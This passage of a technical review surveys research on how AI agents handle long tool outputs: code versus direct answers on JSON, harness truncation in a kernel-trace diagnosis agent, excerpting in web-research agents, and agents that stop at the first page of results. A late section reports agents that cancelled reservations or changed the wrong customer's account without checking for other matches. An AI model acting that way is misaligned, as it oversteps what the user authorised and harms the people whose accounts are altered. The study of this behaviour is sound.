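The paper reports an overall difference of 2% to 47% between the two methods. These figures are percentage points, while its figures for length and position are relative percentages.

Code was more accurate than direct answers on filtering and aggregation questions for nearly every model. According to the paper's text, this held for every model, but its detailed scores include exceptions among models that are weaker at coding, namely Mixtral on both question types and Granite-3.3-8B on aggregation. On extractive questions, direct answers were more accurate for 10 of the 15 models. Copying one value is easy for a model that has found the right record, and writing a program adds new ways to fail, such as looking for a key at the wrong level or treating a price stored as text as a number. The programs from GPT-4o and Claude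 Sonnet 4 almost never crashed, so most of their wrong answers came from code that ran but returned the wrong result.

Scoring by exact match makes the advantage of code look larger than it is, because extra text is penalized and a program returns only a value. GPT-oss-120b scored zero on 394 filtering questions when it answered directly, yet got more than half of the aggregation questions right, which looks more like a problem with answer format than an inability to read the JSON. The five models that did better with code on extraction all scored 17% or less on filtering when they answered directly. One of them, a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, wrote an average of 1,044 characters per response on about 500 questions whose correct answers average six characters.

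The researchers also scored answers with a lenient measure that accepts any response containing the correct answer. By this measure, direct answers beat code for 6 of the 15 models on filtering and for 5 on aggregation. When the prompt told the models to reason step by step, those numbers rose to 8 and 10. The evidence for code therefore comes partly from models that answered without reasoning first, which many current models no longer do by default. Code is still a good choice for an agent that has to pass an exact value to its next tool, since surrounding text can break the next call.

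Choosing the method by question type would work better than using one method for every question. If GPT-4o had answered the extractive questions directly and written code for the rest, with a schema in both cases, it would have scored about 80% overall, compared with 75% using only code and 64% using only direct answers. This estimate assumes that the questions are sorted correctly. GPT-4o put 77% of them in the right category, and DeepSeek-V3 put 80%.

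All three types of question are about fields with definite values, which programs handle well. "Which tickets report lost data?" is phrased like a filtering question, but no field contains the answer. A keyword search would miss ticket 37, so a person or a model has to read the messages.

### Schemas and condensed results

A JSON schema lists a result's keys, the type of each value and which records contain which others, but usually not the values themselves. Adding a schema to the prompt raised the overall code score of 14 of the 15 models, by up to 13 points, and left Devstral's unchanged. The benefit makes sense, because a schema supplies what a programmer needs to know. With a schema, GPT-oss-120b scored 83.2%, the highest overall score in the comparison.

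Adding a schema to the prompt did little to improve direct answers. Only six models improved, none by more than 2 points, and Granite's score fell by 14 points. The comparison is slightly confounded because only the prompt without a schema included an instruction not to rephrase the answer. Omitting that instruction could by itself lower scores under exact matching.

A program can process a result that is too long for the model's context window. About a fifth of the results Kate and colleagues collected would not fit into 65,000 tokens, and the longest, from the filings service, had almost 5 million characters. They left these results out of the main tests, so the dataset is easier than the services it came from. To test how well code would work without the full result in the prompt, they replaced it with either the schema alone or the schema and a condensed result. The condensed result kept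 one element of every list, so the model would see one ticket instead of 300 but still see an example of each key.

All models did best with the full result, next best with the condensed one, and worst with the schema alone. A schema may describe a price as text without showing that every price begins with "USD", and a program that tries to compare such prices as numbers will fail. One example is enough to reveal the prefix, but it would not reveal that the first ticket has a customer record and the fortieth does not.

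With condensing, unlike the cuts that harnesses make, the model's code can still read the full data. The model never sees tickets 2 to 300, but its code checks them all. However, the harness has to run this newly written code, which the researchers recommend doing only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or harmful code can do little damage.

### What nesting adds to length

In nested JSON, a model has to keep track of which record each value belongs to. Kate and colleagues give the example of a trip from Munich to Stockholm with a stop in Helsinki. The outer record gives Stockholm as the `arrivalAirport`. That record also contains a list called `legs` with one record per flight, each with its own `arrivalAirport`. When asked for the arrival airport of flight 1406, the leg to Helsinki, the model answered Stockholm, which is the `arrivalAirport` of the whole trip. This mistake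 would be much harder to make in a flat list with one row per flight.

Such cases show that nesting can cause errors. To estimate how many, the researchers used the programs behind the correct answers to strip each JSON result down to the parts that mattered. Accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model, and they attribute the earlier errors to complex structure. However, the stripped results were also much shorter, at about 5,000 characters instead of 61,000, and had fewer similar keys to confuse. (The hotel-room service, for instance, returns `name`, `room_name` and `name_without_policy`, all with different values.) Any of these changes could have produced the gain.

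Neither IBM paper found a clear relationship between accuracy and how deeply the answer was nested. *LongFuncEval* found low scores at the seventh level but no trend overall. It notes that it did not control for nesting. Questions at different depths came from different services and asked about different things.

Gu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *StrucText-Eval*, did control depth, by generating artificial data in JSON and seven other formats. Accuracy dropped as the data became deeper and wider, but the samples and correct answers also became longer. With one branch at each level, going from one level to three lengthened the average sample from 573 to 5,036 characters and the correct answer from 22 to 312. Writing nested data is a separate difficulty, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Structure-BiEval* across 15 open models of very different sizes.

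A task without any JSON separates depth from length most cleanly. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gave open models a list of one-line functions, each of which called another and added a small number, and asked for the value of the outermost one. The list was padded with comments so that it always had 26 lines and only the depth of the chain changed. Accuracy was 88% to 100% for one function, at most 52% for a chain of four and at most 15% for a chain of eight. When the models could work out one level per query, eight of them improved to between 43% and 99% on chains of eight. Each level of this task requires a calculation that uses the result of the previous one. Nesting in tool output may well be far less harmful, because following `customer` to `plan` requires no calculation.

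For tables, *Cost-Effective Numerical QA over Semi-Structured Table* (2026) comes close to the missing experiment. It added header levels to existing tables while keeping the questions and answers the same. This was done to test SemiBonsai, a system that reconstructs a table's structure before calculating, and the system remained reliable. But extra headers also make a table longer, so the test did not vary depth alone.

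No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of nesting on how well models read JSON. A simple test could store each customer's plan either directly in the ticket or nested four records deep, pad the shallower version to the same number of tokens, and ask the same questions about both. Until someone runs such a test, deep nesting remains a plausible but unmeasured cause of some errors.

### What is known about newer models

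The IBM papers cover models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have published results on the 1,298 questions for a model released in 2026. Wright, Tsay and colleagues (2026) turned the code method into a ready-made agent component in *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* and report an average improvement of 16%, but they tested it on the same 15 models. *TreeAgent* (2026) has a similar range of questions about long JSON, from looking up one record to counting and finding extremes, but uses them to compare memory systems for agents rather than models reading a result directly.

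Related tests suggest that simple lookup has become easy while aggregation still benefits from code. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeats part of an experiment on "recursive language models", which receive a long input as a variable in a program, examine it with code and can query themselves about pieces of it. In the original experiment, GPT-5 and Qwen3 found a single hidden fact almost every time, with or without this method, but the method helped considerably on questions that required combining information from the whole input. The inputs were text, not nested records, but IBM found the same division between extraction and aggregation. With tables, SemiBonsai was more accurate than GPT-5.5 on two of three sets of complex questions and about equal on the third, so handling structure explicitly can still help even when a strong general model is available.

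Agents can now use the code method with tools in general. In programmatic tool calling, as *ProgAgent* (2026) describes it, the model writes a program that calls the tools. The results stay in the program's variables, and only what the program prints enters the prompt. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares this with ordinary JSON calls. It tests whether models make the right calls, but because its functions return no real data, it doesn't test how well models handle the results.

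For the ticket agent, such a program could request all six pages and print only the tickets that meet a condition, so the model would have far less to read. But the code the model wrote could then filter out information it needs. If the program prints only the first 20 messages, or only those with the word "lost", ticket 37 never reaches the prompt.

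## Cutting results at a fixed length: an agent that diagnoses faults from kernel traces

The models in IBM's main tests received every result in full. Sehgal and colleagues studied an agent whose harness, which they had written themselves, cut long results before passing them to the model. For a while, they attributed the agent's failures to the limits of its data.

### The agent and its five stages

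The agent looks for the cause of a fault on a Linux server using a kernel trace, a time-stamped record of what the core of the operating system did, such as starting a process or giving it time on the processor. The server's programs run in containers, which keep groups of processes separate. The researchers cause a fault, for instance by restricting one container's processor time, and the agent has to name the responsible container. It can access the trace only through tools that list processes, summarise activity or run an analysis, and these return JSON.

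Several workers share each investigation. A worker is a subtask with a limited number of turns, and a final phase writes the verdict from what the workers hand over. Sehgal and colleagues divide the path from a tool's output to later runs into five stages:

| Stage | What can go wrong | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The harness cuts a result | It cut 34% of results in 720 runs |
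| Action | A worker runs out of turns | 51% of 554 workers stopped exactly at the limit |
| Retention | The harness drops or resends old turns | Keeping 150,000 characters instead of 80,000 raised token use from 303,000 to 545,000 |
| Transfer | A worker does not hand over what it found | 98 of the 554 workers handed over nothing |
| Persistence | Nothing carries over to the next run | Not measured, since the researchers wanted independent runs |

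Not all of these figures measure lost evidence. A worker that runs out of turns never produces the evidence, and the retention figure is a cost, taken from a single run before and after the change. The transfer failure is closer to a deleted record. When a worker reported nothing, the final phase assumed there was nothing to report, so it treated a worker that had found the culprit but not reported it the same as one that had found nothing.

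### A nearly empty window

In the 720 runs, the tools returned 11,189 results, and the harness cut 3,827 of them to fit a limit of 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,500 tokens. The limit wasn't needed to save space, because the largest prompt in the evaluation contained about 23,000 tokens, 5.75% of the 400,000 the model accepted.

The harness used a prefix slice. A small invented listing shows the effect:

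```
{"started": [
  {"name": "report-job", "pid": 4102, "cpu": 14.0},
  {"name": "backup", "pid": 4117, "cpu": 0.6}],
 "running": [
  {"name": "web", "pid": 212, "cpu": 1.3},
  {"name": "orders", "pid": 340, "cpu": 1.4}]}
```

The `started` list contains programs that began during the trace, and the `running` list those that were already there. With a limit of 100 characters, the model receives this:

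```
{"started": [
  {"name": "report-job", "pid": 4102, "cpu": 14.0},
  {"name": "backup", "pid": 4117, 
```

As with the ticket list, the end of the JSON is missing, and here that includes the entire `running` list. If the tool printed `running` first, the first 100 characters would include both of the older programs and neither of the new ones. A field is lost completely whenever the text before it is longer than the limit. On a busy server, where many programs start during the trace, the `started` list can use up the whole limit, so that even a short `running` list is lost.

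All 3,827 cut results were invalid JSON. Sehgal and colleagues compared two neighbouring lists in 742 calls with cut results. The earlier list reached the model in 99.3% of these calls and the later one in 4.7%.

The agent's accuracy followed the same division. It scored between 40 and 55 out of 60 on faults that start a new process, which appear in the earlier list, and between 0 and 24 out of 60 on faults in containers that were already running, which appear only in the later list. The cut may not explain the whole gap, because a process that appears halfway through a trace may be easier to spot than one that was there all along. Comparing the agent before and after the researchers repaired the cut doesn't reveal much about the cut's effect either, because the repaired version also had two new analysis tools.

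### Replaying the cut without a model

The researchers' transcripts stored both the full result and the text that the model received, a pair of records that *Harness or Model?* lacked. They could therefore apply both the original slice and their repair to 864 recorded results from 31 runs without running a model. The repair, which they call row-aware, cuts according to the result's structure and leaves every field in place. The slice broke every result that exceeded the limit, and the row-aware cut broke none.

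In the invented listing, a row-aware cut might still drop `orders`, but it would keep `report-job` and `web`, so the text given to the model would show that a list of running programs exists.

The slice mostly damaged the output of tools that list things. It broke half of the process listings and 43% of the outputs from the agent's own analyses, but only 1% of short summaries. Overall it affected 2.5% of the calls, so a developer checking results at random would find a broken one about once in 40. Sehgal and colleagues don't explain why the overall share is so much smaller than the 34% in the main evaluation.

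How often a harness truncates results depends on its limit and its tools. *TurnCost* (2026) counted truncation markers in the coding agent SWE-agent, which has a default limit of 100,000 characters and tools that return concise output. Only 518 of 56,164 results (0.92%) had a marker, but these were spread over 367 of the 600 runs, so most runs included at least one truncated result.

The most striking replay used a trace from a real deployment of 21 containers, one of which had too little processor time. That container was one of five Java containers that each accounted for about 1.4% of the kernel's activity, so its share of activity didn't distinguish it from the other four. The process listing for this trace was 33,370 characters long, more than five times the limit. The truncated output contained 30 of the 118 records in the earlier list and none of the 128 records in the later one, which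 included the affected container.

A somewhat higher limit would not have helped. Thirty records took up about 6,000 characters. If the other 88 were of similar length, the later list began around 23,600 characters into the result, and even a limit of 18,000 characters would have cut off the whole list.

### The same defect, put back on purpose

To test how the cut affects an agent's work, Sehgal and colleagues started from the repaired harness and reintroduced its old defects, first one at a time and then all together. They kept the agent, model, tools and task the same and wrote down their predictions before each round. The traces came from a coding agent running under resource limits, so the true cause of each fault was known. Some faults started a new process, some affected a process that was already running, and some traces contained no fault. The experiment had 145 runs.

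The agent scored a point only if it named the culprit in its answer field. An earlier scorer accepted any mention of the right name and gave one configuration 14 out of 15, while the strict rule gave it 2. The researchers noticed the problem after 46 runs and replaced the scorer.

They report four configurations in detail, all for faults that start a new process. "Reversed cut" combines the slice with the opposite key order, and "reversed order only" changes the order without cutting anything. The figures for calls, cut results, computations, yield and tokens are medians per run:

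| Configuration | Correct | Tool calls | Cut results | Computations | Yield | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 | 567,000 |
| Prefix slice | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 | +5% |
| Reversed cut | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 | +14% |
| Reversed order only | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 | −12% |

With the slice, the harness broke 40% of the results in a typical run. The agent still found the culprit every time, but it made 28% more tool calls with the original key order and 43% more with the reversed order.

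Yield is the number of findings an agent records divided by the number of computations it runs. The agent recorded 11 findings in each of the first three configurations but ran 18, 32 and 36 computations, so yield fell from 0.61 to 0.34 and then 0.31. Yield doesn't measure whether the findings were relevant, and the researchers leave that question to later work.

Total tokens rose only 5% under the slice. The agent made more calls, but input per call fell from about 10,700 tokens to about 8,500, presumably because cut results are shorter, and this offset much of the increase. Reversing the keys without a cut should make no difference, yet it came with 9% fewer calls and 12% fewer tokens, which gives an idea of how noisy the figures are. The 5% rise is well within that range, but the near doubling of computations is outside it. All of these runs used the same five recordings, repeated up to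 three times each.

Sehgal and colleagues argue that the extra work is hard to notice because waiting for the model takes up most of an agent's running time, a median of 84% in ten runs of two commercial-grade coding agents. But every additional round of tool calls adds another wait for the model, which seems likely to make the extra work easier to notice. They give no running times for the four configurations. Their other explanation is more convincing. When they gave the agent a written procedure, it reached the same verdict with 35% of the tokens, and a team that saw such an improvement would have little reason to look for a fault in the code that cuts the results.

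### The prediction that failed

The agent named the culprit in all 15 runs with the key order reversed, although the researchers had expected accuracy to fall. In the original order, the culprit was in the list that survived the cut. In the reversed order, it was in the list that the slice deleted, and the transcripts confirm that its name was missing from every process listing the model received.

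The agent found the culprit's name in other results. The culprit was the most active process in the trace, with 14.0% of all kernel events, so it was at or near the top of every table that the agent sorted by activity, and the cut keeps the top of a table. Sehgal and colleagues replaced their prediction with the rule that the cut causes wrong answers only if the agent has no other way to find the missing fact, and that it causes extra work before it causes errors.

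The rule fits the experiment, but the researchers formed it after seeing the results, and the experiment included no clear case of a culprit that the agent had no second way to find. The Java container from the real deployment would be such a case, because it appeared only in the later list and, at 1.4% of the activity, wouldn't stand out in a sorted table.

The effect of the cut was difficult to test. Three early attempts failed because even the repaired agent couldn't find the culprit, so they couldn't show whether the cut prevented a correct diagnosis. The researchers then gave the workers more turns and made sure that none of the repaired agent's results broke off inside a record. On the deployment trace, the repaired agent named the right service in 3 of 6 runs. The agent with the cut did so in 0 of 5, and each of those runs contained 10 to 14 broken results.

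This is the best evidence so far that a cut can change the answer, but it is weak. If the cut made no difference, the three successes among the 11 runs would all fall in the repaired group by chance 12% of the time. All 11 runs also concern the same fault on the same server, and the repaired agent failed in half of its runs for reasons unrelated to missing data. Sehgal and colleagues therefore call the effect on accuracy an open question. To settle it, they plan to use a quiet culprit that the repaired agent reliably finds, change only how the harness delivers results, and test several independent faults. Until then, the low scores for containers that were already running could come mostly from the cut or mostly from the difficulty of the task.

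### Cutters in seven frameworks

To check for the same defect elsewhere, the researchers read the truncation code in recent releases of seven packages for building agents: langchain-core, langchain, smolagents, openai-agents, autogen-agentchat, pyautogen and crewai. Two have general-purpose cutters that go by position alone: langchain-core, with its 500-character slice, and smolagents, which deletes the middle of any result longer than 20,000 characters. On the deployment trace, the smolagents cutter would probably have kept much of the later list, but as broken JSON. Three frameworks don't cut tool output at all, so it can fill the context window, and another trims only its own tracing data. The remaining cutter, which handles shell output, is the only one that takes the structure of the output into account.

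The finding about langchain-core may be narrower than it sounds. LangChain's reference documentation describes a function that turns a conversation's history into plain text and limits the results of "server" tools, which run on the model provider's side, to 500 characters. If this is the truncation the survey found, it matters when a program converts the history to text, for example to have it summarised, and an ordinary tool result would reach the model without passing through this function. The survey shows that such code exists, but not how often agents run it. Sehgal and colleagues measured actual losses in only one harness.

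### Research agents that receive the top of a page

Agents that answer questions by searching the web also commonly take a prefix slice. Their data is prose, so the slice doesn't break any JSON, but it still removes the lower part of the page.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tests agents on 830 difficult questions using a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. To save tokens, its standard setup shows the agent only the first 512 tokens of each document that a search returns. The documents average 7,846 tokens, so the agent sees about 7% of an average one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% of the questions this way. With a tool for reading whole documents, it answered 43.6%, although it used the tool less than twice per question. The small open model Qwen3-32B used the tool about once every four questions and improved only from 10.4% to 11.7%.

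When the researchers put all the relevant documents into the prompt, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of questions correctly, so reading was clearly not the main obstacle. But this comparison removes both truncation and the need to search, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from truncation.

Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, came closer to isolating it. They gave two open models the same questions under three conditions. In one, a search returned the first 512 tokens of each document. In another, the agent could also open the full document. In the last, the researchers split every document into passages of up to 250 words beforehand, so that a search could return any part of it. These are the percentages of correct answers with three of their search systems:

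| Model and search system | First 512 tokens | First 512 tokens plus reader | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, SPLADE-v3 | 47.6 | 52.9 | 51.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, ColBERTv2 | 48.1 | 53.8 | 52.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, BM25 | 25.9 | 30.1 | 57.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, SPLADE-v3 | 44.8 | 52.5 | 46.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, ColBERTv2 | 43.0 | 53.5 | 46.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, BM25 | 19.6 | 26.3 | 44.5 |

The reader helped with all five search systems in the study, adding 3 to 6 points for gpt-oss-20b and 7 to 11 for GLM-4.7-Flash, which opened more documents. But when the agent already received passages, a reader made gpt-oss-20b slightly worse, presumably because the model spent tokens on text that the search could have supplied in smaller pieces.

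The largest difference in the table, 31 points between cut documents and passages for gpt-oss-20b with BM25, arose mostly because the search returned the wrong documents, not because the documents were cut. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and its default settings handled long documents badly. When Meng and colleagues let it index only the first 512 tokens of each document, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 51.3%, even though the agent still received the same 512 tokens per document.

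The smaller gains from passages can also be explained by their length. Passages average fewer than 512 tokens, so the agent can search more often before it fills its context window, and a run that hits a limit counts as wrong. With SPLADE-v3, gpt-oss-20b finished 98% of its runs on passages and 82% on cut documents. Among finished runs, it was right in about 53% with passages and 58% with cut documents. The finished runs may have been on easier questions, but the passages' advantage here seems to come from saving space in the context window. The gain from the reader for the same model is better evidence that cutting documents causes a real loss, because the share of finished runs hardly changed.

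A search can also choose which part of a page to show. The harness in *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) first finds promising passages of up to 1,024 tokens, then divides each into about 20 overlapping segments. It scores each segment by finding the closest match for every word piece in the query and adding up the similarities, then returns the segment with the highest score. The agent can request more text around anything it has found.

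With GPT-5.4, the CORE harness answered 94.9% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions. OpenResearcher, a harness that shows truncated previews and lets the agent open pages, answered 91.5%. On a much larger collection of 553 million documents, CORE scored 68.4% and OpenResearcher 56.1%, but that test had only 57 questions, so the difference is seven answers. CORE also uses a model to rank its results, which OpenResearcher doesn't, so its higher scores could come from better ranking, better excerpts or both.

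Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, a weaker model, did worse when it couldn't read beyond the excerpts it was given. It scored 70.8% with CORE's selected segments alone, compared with 79.9% with OpenResearcher's plain previews and page-opening tool. Its score with CORE rose to 80.1% when it could expand the segments and the harness stopped repeating text it had already shown.

Commercial search services use much higher limits. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, placed random codes at known depths in web pages of up to 2 megabytes and asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to report them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services returned every code. xAI's did too on pages of up to 512 kilobytes, but on pages of 1 and 2 megabytes it returned only the codes in the first half megabyte in every trial. Its answers did not mention that the rest of the page was unread. The server's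 log showed that the complete page was sent each time, so xAI's software discarded the rest after downloading it.

A limit of half a megabyte is about 80 times the kernel-trace agent's, and it will rarely affect ordinary pages, since the median homepage that Chen and colleagues measured was 158 kilobytes. It does affect long reports, logs and tables, and someone reading the answer has no reason to suspect that the second half is missing. Anthropic's service avoided the cut but used about 760,000 input tokens for a 2-megabyte page. OpenAI's token use stayed within a fixed range while its service still returned every code, which suggests that it selects parts of a page to fit the question. Such selection is easy when the question asks for a labelled code, but it may work less well for a fact like the missing notes in ticket 37, which shares no words with the question.

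## Stopping at the first page: coding agents that did not ask for more

A tool that returns long results in pages discards nothing, but the agent has to decide whether another page is worth a call. Stopping too early causes a follow-up loss. Researchers had a theory of this kind of decision long before language models, first for animals looking for food and later for people looking for information.

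### When stopping early makes sense

In 1973 the ecologist Eric Charnov modelled how long an animal should feed in one patch, such as a berry bush, before moving to a fresh one. *Optimal Foraging Theory* (Pyke, 2019) introduces the field with this model. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) applied the same reasoning to people searching for information.

Their theory has three parts, summarised in *Information Farming* (Azzopardi and Roegiest, 2026). The patch model describes how long a searcher stays in a patch, which is a place where useful items lie together, such as a website or a list of search results. Information scent consists of cues, such as titles and highlighted words, that the searcher uses to guess whether something is worth opening. The diet model describes which kinds of items the searcher should pursue.

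Charnov's rule is to leave a patch when its next yield falls below the average rate of gain available elsewhere. The rate is

R = gain / (time between patches + time within the patch).

Suppose a new search takes 2 units of effort and each page of results takes 1. In a ranked list, the first page has 6 useful items on average, the second 1.5 and the third 0.5. In an unranked list, every page has an average of 3.

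| Pages read | Total cost | Ranked: items so far | Ranked: rate | Unranked: items so far | Unranked: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 9 | 1.8 |

The searcher should stop after page one of the ranked list and start a new search, because page two would add only 1.5 items for one unit of effort, less than the average of 2.0. It is best to keep reading the unranked list, since each further page adds 3 items per unit of effort, more than the average so far. If a new search took 10 units of effort instead of 2, the ranked list would yield an average of 0.55, 0.63 and 0.62 items per unit after one, two and three pages, so the searcher should read two pages.

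The rule assumes that useful items are interchangeable and that another patch is always available. Neither assumption holds for an agent that has to find the one ticket about lost data among 300. If that ticket is equally likely to be on any of the six pages, the chance of finding it on the first is 1 in 6. If it isn't there, the chance of finding it on the second is 1 in 5, then 1 in 4 on the third, and after five pages without it, it must be on the sixth. Each page without the ticket therefore makes the next one more worth reading, whereas a berry bush becomes less attractive as the animal feeds.

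This depends on the agent knowing that such a ticket exists. If there is only a 50% chance that it exists, the chance of finding it on the next page rises much more slowly, from 8% for the first page to 14% for the last. But an agent that wants to report that no ticket mentions lost data has to read all six pages, whatever the odds.

*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that top-ranked search results attract a disproportionate share of people's attention. Favouring these results is sensible as long as the search engine ranks well, but the habit seems hard to change. In a randomised trial, 261 people each used a search engine to answer a medical question, and one group also had a chatbot that encouraged them to check claims against other sources. Bink and colleagues expected this group to open more results and make more searches, but found no significant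 increase, largely because chatting took time away from searching.

### Logs without a second request

No agent in Petrova and colleagues' logs ever requested more than the first part of a result. The logs come from middleware that connects coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, to seven online services such as a code host, two project trackers and a chat platform. Results were often long. For example, 28% of requests for the contents of a proposed code change returned more than 8,000 tokens. When a result exceeded its budget, the agent could use a cursor to request the next part.

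The paper doesn't say how many shortened results the agents received, so it's hard to tell how much the zero means. Zero requests after 300 independent shortened results would make a true rate above about 1% unlikely, but after only 30, the true rate could still be 10%. An agent might also have run a narrower search later, which wouldn't count as requesting a second part.

The finding comes from a single deployment. Petrova and colleagues write in one place that it does not generalize to logs from two other teams, and in another that nobody has verified it there. The second description seems more accurate, because the other teams supplied only summary statistics about file searches, which are not enough to confirm or contradict the finding.

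If agents read only the first part of a result, it matters what the middleware puts there. Petrova and colleagues treat this as a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. Each item *i* has a cost *cᵢ* in tokens and an estimated value *vᵢ*, and *zᵢ* is 1 if the middleware includes the item and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to

maximise Σ *vᵢzᵢ*, subject to Σ *cᵢzᵢ* ≤ *B*,

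where *B* is the token budget. Their software takes items in order of value per token until the budget runs out. This shortcut can go wrong. With a budget of 10, it would take an item worth 9 that costs 6 and then have no room for two others that cost 5 each and are worth 7 and 6, although those two together are worth 13. In the researchers' tests, an exact solution brought no measurable improvement, presumably because the items were file paths of similar length.

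Estimating the values is harder. The researchers compared six rules for estimating them on 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests with known correct changes. A simulated file search returned up to 50 paths per task, and each rule ranked them. The main rule splits the path and the task description into word pieces and measures their overlap. For the path `billing/export_notes.py` and the description "export loses notes", two pieces match, out of four in the path and three in the description, so the similarity is 2/√(4 × 3), or about 0.58.

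| Ranking rule | Tasks with the right file first |
|---|---|
| Reverse of the search tool's order | 2.6% |
| Random | 22.6% |
| The search tool's own order | 24.2% |
| Keywords plus folder depth, file type, recency and file name | 30.2% |
| Keywords | 35.0% |
| Keywords, or the tool's order if no keyword matches | 35.8% |

The tool orders results by folder structure, which does hardly better than chance. In foraging terms, this is an unranked patch, where stopping early is a poor strategy. Adding four more signals to the keywords made the ranking 4.8 points worse. No ranking could help with 221 of the tasks, because the search had not found the right file.

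### Included, but not first

Petrova and colleagues then tested whether a better ranking leads to better answers. They took 100 tasks for which the search had found the right file, gave five models the task description and the ranked list, and asked each to name the file most likely to need changing. In this easier set, the keyword rules raised the share of tasks with the right file first from 50% to between 70% and 72%. The percentages of correct answers barely changed:

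| Model | Tool's order | Keyword order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.8 | 93.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 93.3 | 90.5 |
| gemma4:26b | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| gpt-oss:20b | 81.8 | 82.5 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and they don't all point the same way. The researchers conclude that the right file has to be in the first part of the result, but its rank there doesn't matter. This agrees with the small position effects that newer models show when they look for one document among 20. Order may matter more when an agent chooses among several acceptable items, such as products in a shop.

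The prompt makes the result weaker than it looks. It included an instruction to ignore the order of the list, so the test can't show how order affects models that aren't given that instruction. It also described a match between words in the task and words in the path as the strongest signal. This is much the same rule as the keyword ranking uses, so the ranking could add little.

A small benefit from better ranking also remains possible. In pooled results from the four models that ran the keyword rule with its fallback, that rule was ahead at every budget, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. In the hardest cases, where the budget was smallest and the tool had not put the right file first, accuracy rose from 79% to 83%.

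The claim about inclusion is plausible, but the experiment hardly tested it. Even the smallest budget, 1,000 tokens, had room for at least ten paths, and the scores were nearly the same at all four budgets. The closest thing to a direct test happened by accident, when the keyword rule ran without its fallback and returned an empty list whenever no path shared a word with the task. The three models that ran with this version scored 1.5 to 2.8 points lower than with the tool's order.

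Each model also answered in a single turn and could not request more files or open one. In one half of the paper, the missing second requests were to online services that offer a cursor. The ranked lists in the other half imitate shell searches, which normally have none. The paper therefore contains no case of an agent that could have read further down one of these lists but chose not to.

### Agents that do ask for more

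Some newer models do look further when a result says that there is more. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested this with requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". In the critical cases, two reservations fit the name, and cancelling could not be undone. The agent could search, open a record and cancel, and its standing instructions described only its role. The researchers built 16 such tasks and varied what the search returned. They ran 36 earlier models and, in October 2026, the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. These are the percentages of runs in which the agent went ahead with the action:

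| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| The first match and a note that others may exist | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| The first match and a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both matches | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

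(For the row with the note, one of the earlier models has no result.)

The row with the count is the most like a first page with a cursor. The result contained `total_matches: 2` and `has_more: true`, and one more search call would have returned the second record. Most of the earlier models opened that record in fewer than half of their runs, while the newest Claude and GPT models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened it every time. The earlier models rarely took the action in runs where they had opened the second record, but took it in about three quarters of the runs where they had not.

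Most earlier models gave the right number when asked separately how many records matched, so failing to notice the count does not explain this behavior. MiniMax M2.5 mentioned the count in its reasoning in 27 of the 30 runs in which it then acted anyway. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the second record from under 10% to over 90%.

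Adding a one-line instruction also helped. It told the agent to act only within what the user's words authorised, and to ask if several records fitted. This cut the earlier models' rate of acting after a count from 54% to 9%, but for most of these models it also reduced acting by more than 20 percentage points when only one record existed and the request was clear.

These results are the main evidence against treating first-page stopping as a fixed trait of agents, but they don't directly contradict the middleware logs. Zhao and colleagues used a page with a single record, a second record one call away and an action that could harm someone. An agent reading a long list of issues has less reason to suspect that the next page matters, and that page takes more work to read. Nobody appears to have repeated the log study with the newest models.

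Even the newest models acted almost every time when the search returned the first match and gave no sign of another, which is a delivery loss rather than a follow-up loss. Many tools hide further matches this way. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools, and among those from agent toolkits and Model Context Protocol servers that limit their results, about two in five gave no count, cursor or notice. The sample was chosen by hand, so the true share could differ. One wrapper for the payment service Stripe drops the `has_more` field that Stripe supplies, whereas the page-safe tools in *Stratum* (2026) send such a field with every response.

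To see how much harm a silent limit can do, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode to tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The original lookup tool returns only the first match. When that match was the wrong customer, 13 models, 12 of them from the earlier group, changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest did so in about a fifth.

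### Tasks that need every page

Some tasks, such as adding up all of a month's payments or following every artist in a music library, require the complete list. An agent that stops early gets these tasks wrong even if everything it read was relevant.

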